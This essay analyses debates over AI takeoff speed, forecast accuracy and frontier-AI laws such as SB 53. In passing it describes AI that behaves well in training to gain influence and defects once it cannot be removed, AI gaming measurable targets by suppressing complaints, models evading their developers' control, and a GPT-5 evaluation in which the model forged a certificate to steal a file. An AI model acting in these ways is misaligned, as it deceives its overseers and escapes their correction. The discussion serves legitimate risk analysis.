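Even so, they did not oppose AI regulation. They supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protections, legal protection for independent researchers and more technical expertise in government. They thought these policies would help however AI developed. They were more cautious about promoting open models, which would spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

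Their list overlaps heavily with California's SB 53. They generally preferred to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, but they made an exception for transparency. So someone can reject a fast takeoff, distrust forecasts of catastrophe and oppose licensing, and still accept the main parts of a frontier AI bill like SB 53.

### The objection to "normal" as "trivial"

GPT-5 brought the essay a surge of new readers. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, its authors wrote that anyone whom the disappointing launch had nudged toward their view had possibly misunderstood it. They predicted slow effects on society even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a bad model nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about their view. They also asked how reliable people's evidence could be if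 an update to one product changed their view of where AI was heading.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered GPT-5 a success in one respect. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5's router began choosing the model for them. To Narayanan and Kapoor, this showed that use can lag far behind invention, and that a change in the product can matter a lot even when the model itself has improved only modestly.

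In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the idea that "normal" meant there was nothing to worry about. Cars and social media had changed society in ways that few people foresaw, and chatbots were already doing so through AI companions and some users' delusions. They thought the difficulty of predicting such effects made AI a more serious challenge for policymakers, who would have to respond quickly to harms they had not expected.

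### From pace to policy

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Members of the *AI 2027* group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for an AI that could do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five still agreed that the law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training, and that whistleblowers needed stronger protection. They also agreed that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, which is a reason for disclosure even if such an improvement is unlikely.

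People who expect rapid progress can also oppose strict regulation. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, expected more powerful models to bring additional risks but still wanted the Trump administration to keep its light-touch approach. He feared that tightening the rules after every advance would stifle the technology before anyone understood its benefits.

A forecast of AI progress mainly helps a legislator estimate how soon certain dangers might arise. To decide on a particular rule, the legislator also has to judge what harm AI is already doing, how much of it the rule would prevent, what the rule would cost and who would pay. City Journal and Kaymakci could have agreed on every forecast and still disagreed about regulation, because City Journal counted the hours that startups spend on compliance, while Kaymakci counted the losses to customers and pension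 savers when companies overpromise.

Slower progress can even reduce a rule's drawbacks. Sacks feared that waiting for government approval of new models would make the United States lose its lead, but a delay of several months would matter much less if each model were only slightly better than the last.

The best case for waiting is that legislators will know more later, which matters most for rules that are expensive or hard to reverse. It is a poor argument against incident reports and disclosure requirements, because these would supply much of the information legislators are waiting for. Narayanan and Kapoor called such measures "evidence-seeking policies" and recommended them because nobody could be sure how AI would develop.

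## What had AI safety advocates predicted?

People who worried about advanced AI had never all shared the prediction that Sacks attributed to them. They had disagreed about takeoff since at least 2008, with some expecting one project to leap far ahead of everyone else and others expecting a gradual transition with many competitors. The best-known forecasts with dates pointed to late 2026 or later.

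### A sudden leap by one project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to the opponent Sacks described. In 2008 he publicly debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would quickly make it superintelligent. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky expected this to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

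Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, wrote the best-known account of the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely. In a fast takeoff, he argued, two projects would probably not reach the critical stage together, so the first might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. In a slow takeoff, rivals would have time to catch up. Bostrom also devoted a chapter to worlds with many competing superintelligences, which he thought had their own dangers.

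So Sacks was summarizing a real view. But neither man had predicted that a takeoff would begin by 2025, or that the leading model would pull ahead of its rivals on benchmarks in the years before a takeoff. Yudkowsky expected very little warning. As Astral Codex Ten explained his view, the conventional wisdom when the leap came would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away. He also expected the leap to come from a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale.

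Comparing commercial products cannot refute a view like that. This also limits the view's use as a guide to policy, because it is consistent with both an eventful and an uneventful 2025 and gives legislators little to check.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method of training AI with human feedback, argued against expecting a sudden leap in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

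World output currently grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow about 19 percent a year, and to double in one year, 100 percent. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 percent a year). The definition requires only that the economy grow very rapidly before growth becomes explosive, and doesn't specify how quickly AI itself improves.

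"Slow" is misleading here, since 19 percent is more than six times the present rate. Christiano pointed out that AI would have larger effects earlier in a slow takeoff, because systems well short of superintelligence would already be transforming the world.

He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Likewise, if a company could raise money to train an AGI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could profitably have raised half as much to train one able to transform the world but not take it over. Investors would be looking for such opportunities at every stage, so a single project would have little chance of going from obscurity to dominance.

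Alexander argued that a gradual takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and bring governments in, and that the outcome would depend on competition among companies and states, with nobody in overall control. He concluded that the slower the takeoff someone expected, the more that person should work on steering government and corporate policy, whereas Sacks drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise.

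Sacks ended his post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, by calling the spread of AI capabilities good news "that the Doomers did not expect". Christiano, who took the risk of catastrophe seriously, had expected something very similar seven years earlier, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows that they disagreed even about what evidence would count.

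Yudkowsky's main objection was that a technology can contain most of the ideas behind its successor and have almost none of its effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10 percent of their impact on the world. Christiano had anticipated this example. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology, so a small change could improve those abilities enormously. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so he thought they would not leave an easy improvement unused for long.

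Yudkowsky did not think this answered the point. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. He inferred that a small change in design can produce a wide range of abilities at once, and that AI researchers might come across such a change too.

They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought the mediocre AI might come only a month or even an hour earlier. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change in how many neutrons each generation produces can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about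 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001, the number grows by about the same factor.

The economic definition did not persuade him either. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep useful AI out of the economy, since a machine that can build houses adds nothing to output where building houses is illegal. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, shared some of his doubts about the measure. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that people gave economic growth too much weight when they forecast AI.

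Both sides pointed to historical precedents, which did not settle the matter. Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, which abruptly surpassed earlier Go software. Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution and chess programs, which had improved steadily for decades. Alexander called this exchange of precedents "reference class tennis".

The clustering of models in August 2025 looked more like what Christiano expected than what Yudkowsky did. But it could not show which of them was right, because Christiano's four-year doubling had not happened and Yudkowsky's leap could still come without warning.

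### What *AI 2027* forecast

The most detailed takeoff forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025, four months before GPT-5. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by automating its own research.

*AI 2027* calls its chapter on mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents". In the scenario, AI assistants can order a burrito but struggle to win users, and stories of their bungled tasks circulate online. Meanwhile, away from public attention, specialized coding agents begin to change how programmers work. The public mood turns only in late 2026, when people stop thinking that "maybe the hype will blow over". A disappointing product in August 2025 was therefore consistent with the scenario.

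*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025, and the best Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026. In early 2026 several competitors, including one that lets people download its model, match or beat OpenBrain's older public system. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one it has been using internally. This leapfrogging happens about a year before the scenario's rapid takeoff, though Sacks thought this sort of leapfrogging ruled one out.

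By early 2026, AI assistance lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. A new model raises this to three times the normal rate in January 2027. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its progress on algorithms is only four times the normal rate because coding is just one part of research. By the end of 2027, AI surpasses people at everything.

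AI 2027 said that this last stage, from an AI that could mostly do a research engineer's job to one better than people at all tasks, might go about five times slower or faster than depicted. It also called its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extended existing trends. After 2026, AI's effect on its own development made the trends hard to predict.

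The AI Futures Project's takeoff scenario does not fit neatly into the older debate over slow and fast takeoff. The group wrote that its model contained no discontinuities, only curves that "grow very very fast". The scenario would probably still count as fast by Christiano's definition, because it leaves no time for world output to double over four years first.

### The authors' own dates

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. A paragraph added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecast's modal year for AGI at publication. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will have arrived. Someone can think 2027 is likelier than any other year and still expect AGI to come later.

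When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. By August, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029. The group complained that newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the year it had originally considered most likely with its new medians, but admitted that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently.

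In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timelines, misalignment and government involvement. They then filled in many specific details that they knew were individually unlikely. This is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it makes the scenario harder to grade because a reader cannot always tell which parts were forecasts and which were filled in.

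### How the scenario has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group preferred this figure, which averages by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

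The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. The forecast was for the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey by the forecasting group AI Digest in which respondents also overestimated the score. They expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the actual result was 81 percent.

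The scenario also overestimated how quickly training runs would grow. The forecasters believed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The scenario forecast that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

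Progress on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, was slightly ahead of a central run of the 2025 model, but went at only two thirds of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

Sacks was right about the size of the lead. The authors had imagined the top American company three to nine months ahead of its nearest rivals, but later estimated its lead at zero to two months. A reader commented under the post that it might not make sense to speak of a leader, since the companies were now ahead in different areas, as Sacks had also observed in August.

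The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, agents had struggled to reach a wide audience, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by early September 2025, when talk of a slowdown was at its height. Its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for when an AI could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because the group had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, from the calculation. The group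 also recorded new errors. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. AI had also become less of a public concern than the group expected, at least in the survey it had chosen.

Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that this put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expected that in 2027 an AI would be able to do a company's research without any human researchers, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

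This is strong evidence that the slower pace of 2025 did not last, but it depends heavily on one report whose plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It also showed that the group had erred in the other direction, by underestimating the chance of a speedup. Less than three months earlier, even using the most aggressive version of its model, the group had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

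### Amodei, Clark and Aschenbrenner

Some of the forecasts most at risk of being proven wrong were about capabilities and did not involve a takeoff. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of all code within three to six months, as Fore (2025) reported that week in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. He expected it to write essentially all code within a year.

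Amodei's prediction had failed by the time its six months ended in September 2025. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share of code written by AI at about 20 to 40 percent in most businesses, though it misstated his window as six to nine months. The forecast was largely true of Anthropic, which said that Claude had written almost all of a new product called Claude Cowork, but Amodei had not limited his claim to his own company. The share of code that AI writes also may not reflect how useful AI is. In a randomized trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that open-source programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI.

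Despite his error on coding, Amodei said in a later interview with Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is wide enough to cover the error, which is a reason not to give much weight to his claim.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that "powerful AI" was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Amodei had defined the term in a 2024 essay as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave the company credit for making a forecast at all but wished it had been more precise and included intermediate predictions. The group restated the forecast in testable terms and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true by early 2027. That estimate predates the acceleration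 METR reported.

As of early December 2026, Clark's deadline is still a few weeks away. In November, Lifland and his co-authors, who are among the most bullish forecasters, gave only a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as Amodei's. Clark's prediction was therefore probably too early, but "buildable" is a flexible word, and he could argue that a company knew how to make such a system before it made one.

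Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his major predictions. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open, and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and Sacks's forecast on that point was better.

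| Author | Date | Claim | Testable by | Result as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008, 2021 | AI goes from human level to superintelligence very quickly, with little warning | No date given | Open |
| Bostrom | 2014 | In a fast takeoff, the first project could gain a decisive advantage | No date given | Open |
| Christiano | 2018 | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | When output first doubles in one year | Open; neither doubling has happened |
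| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Failed; largely true at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Best SWE-bench Verified score reaches 85 percent | Mid-2025 | Failed; 74.5 percent |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Failed; zero to two months |
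| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder (2027 as the most likely year) | March 2027 in the scenario | Open; authors expect an AI able to replace human researchers in 2027 |
| Clark | August 2025 | Powerful AI is buildable | End of 2026 | Open, but unlikely |

### What August 2025 could refute

When Sacks posted on 9 August, the forecasts about SWE-bench and a $500 billion valuation by June had already failed. Amodei's prediction had a month left but was clearly unlikely to come true, since Microsoft's chief executive estimated that AI wrote 30 percent of his company's code. These misses showed that some prominent forecasters had overestimated how fast AI would advance in the short run. None of the forecasts was about a model that improves itself and becomes far more capable than its rivals.

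Sacks's description fits Yudkowsky well, and it fits Bostrom if one adds that he tied a single winner to a fast takeoff. It matches the ending of *AI 2027* but not the dates, and it omits the close competition that the scenario predicts along the way. It is the opposite of Christiano's position. Sacks attributed a single prediction to people who disagreed about the point at issue.

Krishnan had a better case that AGI was further off than some had thought, because Kokotajlo was pushing back his own median forecast that same month. But Kokotajlo moved it only to the end of 2029, and none of the dates in prominent AGI forecasts had arrived yet.

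The narrow lead among companies deserves more weight than the other misses because it contradicted a specific forecast and supported Sacks's account of the industry. But in *AI 2027*, a company pulls away because AI is speeding up its research, and in August 2025 AI had barely begun to do that anywhere. The close race that summer was therefore weak evidence of what would happen once AI did speed up research. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic reached that stage in late 2026, and whether its rivals can keep up is a much better test of the prediction than anything Sacks could have observed.

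## Does catastrophic risk depend on a fast takeoff?

Most of the dangers that legislators had in mind do not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Even if Sacks was right that no company was about to build a runaway superintelligence, that would make frontier rules unnecessary only if AI could not cause a catastrophe in any other way.

### Four separate questions

The slowdown narrative conflated four questions: when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how many developers will share the lead, and whether people can control AI systems and prevent their misuse. Krishnan's claim was about when AGI will arrive, while Sacks's was about takeoff speed and the number of leading developers. Sacks said less about control and misuse.

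AGI timelines, takeoff speed, the gap between companies, and the risks of misuse and loss of control can combine in almost any way. AGI might be thirty years away while a much more limited model helps someone make a dangerous virus next year. One company might dominate even in a slow takeoff, while five might stay level throughout a fast one if they automated their research at about the same time. A program also doesn't need intelligence to escape control, since a computer worm can spread further than its author intended.

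People can also change their minds about one question without changing their minds about the others. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought that AI might advance very fast in 2025, and that by August models could complete half of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours. That did not happen, and he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely. But he also thought progress that year had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate.

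### What the California and New York laws cover

Whether a catastrophe requires a takeoff depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the final text. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The July bill had set the number at 100. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a model does one of the following:

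- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

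New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this term with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's definition. The amended text from the New York State Senate has California's thresholds of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion, and its requirement of a single incident.

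None of these definitions mentions AGI, superintelligence or takeoff. The June version of the New York bill came closest in a separate passage, which required developers to test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Using a model to build another is a step toward self-improvement, but developers would have had to run the test whether or not anyone expected a takeoff.

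California's legislators did rely on a claim about AI progress. Their findings describe the frontier of AI as rapidly evolving, and cite advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risk from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. If AI had stopped improving at a harmless level, the law would have had little purpose. But a legislator could accept those findings and still expect many companies to improve their models gradually for decades.

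### Biological weapons

On the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and to activate the corresponding safeguards, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

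This decision did not reflect a leap in ability. *ChatGPT agent* reports that OpenAI had already treated an earlier product, an assistant that could use a computer to carry out tasks, as High on the same precautionary grounds. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, found GPT-5's reasoning model about as capable as its predecessor, o3. GPT-5 scored 41.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, essentially the same as o3's 42.0 percent. Human experts averaged 22.6 percent, even on questions chosen to suit each expert.

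Comparing GPT-5 with o3 alone would have shown no progress in virology, though both models scored far above the experts. A model capable enough to help someone planning an attack would be just as useful to that person if the previous model had been equally capable.

High scores on written questions do not show that a novice could make a weapon, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In one SecureBio test, a model had to program a laboratory robot to assemble pieces of DNA. A version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse scored 0.15, below the human baseline of 0.22. In SecureBio's longer tests, the model with safeguards refused every prompt.

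Safeguards are less useful on models that people can download and alter. OpenAI also released models of this kind in August 2025, after concluding that they might add marginally to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. Obsolete pointed out that a series of marginal additions could eventually produce a model able to guide someone through every step of starting a pandemic. The developer could not recall such a model after releasing it. Comparing each new model with the last would not reveal the danger, but comparing it with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, might.

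OpenAI also tested how well GPT-5 could do the work of AI researchers and engineers. It found modest improvement and placed the model below its High threshold for self-improvement. The system card supported Sacks on this point, since GPT-5 showed no sign of starting a takeoff. But OpenAI still thought the model needed precautions against biological weapons.

### Cyberattacks and accidents

GPT-5 was also below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that its reasoning model solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

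Even so, GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. In one, it had to steal a file from a computer on a small network. GPT-5 found the computer's activity logs on a shared drive and worked out how the computer proved its identity to a server. It then forged a security certificate, redirected the computer's traffic to itself, posed as the server and asked for the file.

A dangerous ability could develop over a series of ordinary releases, even if no single release looked like a breakthrough. A few releases might take a model from solving medium-difficulty cybersecurity challenges to solving hard ones. Software is also easy to copy, so an attacker who found a flaw in a widely used program could exploit it in thousands of places.

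California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directed a model would seem to fall outside that part of the law and would instead face the ordinary criminal law that Sacks preferred. A legislator worried mainly about human hackers would therefore have less reason to support SB 53 than one worried about autonomous attacks.

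Accidents can happen without a criminal or an especially capable system. The hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases was dangerous because doctors might trust it. Such a failure could hurt many patients, but a society-wide disaster would probably require many systems to fail together.

Paul Christiano described how that might happen in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, published a year after he made his case for a gradual takeoff. In his scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would put some automated systems in conditions unlike those in their training. These systems would fail and disrupt others, which would fail in turn, and frightened people would make matters worse. A society that depended on automation might be unable to recover.

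Christiano was most concerned about AI systems that had learned to seek influence. Such a system would behave well in training because that would lead people to give it more influence, but it might stop once a crisis left people unable to remove it. He did not know how often training would produce such systems. He also warned that developers who promptly fixed every small failure might never see a medium-sized one that alerted them to the larger danger.

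In this scenario, gradual progress can lead to a sudden collapse. Christiano wrote that a fast takeoff could be "a key risk factor", but that he was "scared even if we have several years".

### Gradual loss of influence

Christiano's essay also describes a catastrophe that doesn't involve a collapse. He argued that AI would be much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they actually care about. For example, a police department can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it is preventing crime. A powerful AI told to reduce reports might learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security.

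In Christiano's scenario, officials would correct the obvious abuses for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complex for people to understand. Many people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone recognized that people had lost control.

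Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked out a similar scenario in more detail. They argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work to function. In the United States, pay for labor is about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of demand, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

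Companies and governments would depend less on people if AI did most of the work. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that did not. Workers would gain little by striking if AI could replace them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. In a milder version, people remain wealthy but lose their say over where the economy is going. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer meet their basic needs.

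This process requires AI that can replace people in almost all kinds of work, but it does not require one AI to pull far ahead of the others or any AI to plan a takeover. The scenario could not have happened if progress had stopped for good in August 2025, but slow progress would only postpone it.

The scenario is also a poor argument for SB 53, because a gradual loss of influence is not a "single incident". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as a distinct risk that arises from many AI systems and has no single defining event. The paper concludes that much of the management of this risk would come after release, in deciding how to integrate AI into society and making sure people's needs are met. Someone who feared gradual disempowerment might therefore care more about tax and employment policy than about developers' safety plans.

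The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubted that people would give up their influence so passively. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argued that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as political opposition. He pointed out that people act on what they expect, so customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could provoke a strong reaction before anyone had lost it.

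Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make coordination harder. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people organize while employers and governments still need them. A slower transition would give them more time to do so, which supports Jedlička's side. But he did not conclude that the future would be safe, because he thought conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could be among the technology's most serious effects.

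### How much risk would remain?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what ruling out a fast takeoff would achieve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff and an 80 percent chance of gradual progress. The same person puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if takeoff is fast and 10 percent if progress is gradual. The overall risk is then:

(0.20 × 0.40) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, or 16 percent.

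If this person becomes certain that takeoff will not be fast, the risk falls to 10 percent. The first half of the sum drops to zero, and the second half rises from 8 to 10 percent because gradual progress, which carries a 10 percent risk, is now certain.

Evidence that only makes a fast takeoff less likely has a smaller effect. If the events of August 2025 had persuaded this person to cut their probability of a fast takeoff from 20 to 10 percent, their estimate of the overall risk would have fallen from 16 to 13 percent.

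The result depends heavily on how dangerous gradual progress is. Someone who put the risk from gradual progress at 1 percent would start with an overall risk of 8.8 percent, and ruling out a fast takeoff would reduce it to 1 percent. Sacks's argument would then remove almost nine tenths of the risk. It would remove a much smaller share for someone who took the risks of biological weapons or gradual disempowerment seriously.

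Even a 10 percent risk would not show that any particular rule was worthwhile. A requirement to test for biological capabilities, for instance, might help prevent an attack but would do little to preserve workers' bargaining power.

### What slower change would make easier

In the first example, ruling out a fast takeoff eliminated more than a third of the risk. Slower change leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, as Scott Alexander had argued. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. On this view, it might even be safer for AGI to arrive soon if that made the takeoff slower.

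Slower change would also weaken the case for emergency measures, such as a halt to all larger training runs. If a company could go from human-level AI to superintelligence within weeks, a government might have to stop it before there was clear evidence of danger. If the same transition took ten years, officials could begin by requiring disclosure and testing, then impose stricter rules if the results were alarming.

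Advocates who had emphasized a sudden leap, as Yudkowsky did, would need a different argument. They could still warn about engineered viruses or the gradual loss of human influence, but those dangers require their own evidence and often different rules. The public could reasonably trust these advocates less if they switched scenarios without admitting that the first had become unlikely.

Greenblatt, who lengthened his AGI forecast after GPT-5, thought takeoff speed mattered much more to the case for AI risk than moderate differences in timelines. He saw little difference in what people should do between a median AGI forecast of 6 years and one of 15. He made an exception for very short timelines, and thought people working on safety should change their strategy substantially if the chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20 to 50 percent.

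By that standard, Sacks raised a more important question than Krishnan. Good evidence of a gradual takeoff would have been a strong reason to reconsider the most drastic proposals, such as stopping the development of larger models. Moving the expected date of AGI from 2031 to 2040 would only have given legislators more time to prepare for the same dangers.

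## Does competition among similar models make regulation unnecessary?

Sacks argued that if several companies have models of similar ability, none can dominate the others, so the government has less need to supervise them. Competition protects people against a single dominant company, but it protects them much less against a terrorist with a downloaded model, and it may make that danger worse.

### The case for relying on rivals

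Sacks only outlined the case, but it can be made in more detail. Suppose five companies have comparable models. If one tried to use its AI to take over markets or institutions, the other four would have the means to expose or resist it. Customers could leave a company that made its model politically biased or neglected security. If criminals used one company's model to search a bank's software for flaws, the bank could use another company's model to find and fix them first. And if one model developed a dangerous fault, hospitals and power companies that used the other four could keep operating.

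Competition also makes abuse by governments harder. An official who wants to suppress an opinion has to persuade only one company if it has a monopoly, but if there are five, at least one might refuse, sue or tell the press. Regulation could weaken this protection if it burdens startups most, as Sacks and City Journal warned. Requiring official approval before release would also give officials power over every company that needs to sell its next model.

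### Which rules depend on fear of a single winner

Some proposals would lose much of their purpose if rival developers were certain to stay level, because they mainly address the risk that one developer will pull far ahead. Examples are a halt to the largest training runs to stop a developer from gaining such a lead, and a requirement that companies tell the government when AI begins to speed up their own research.

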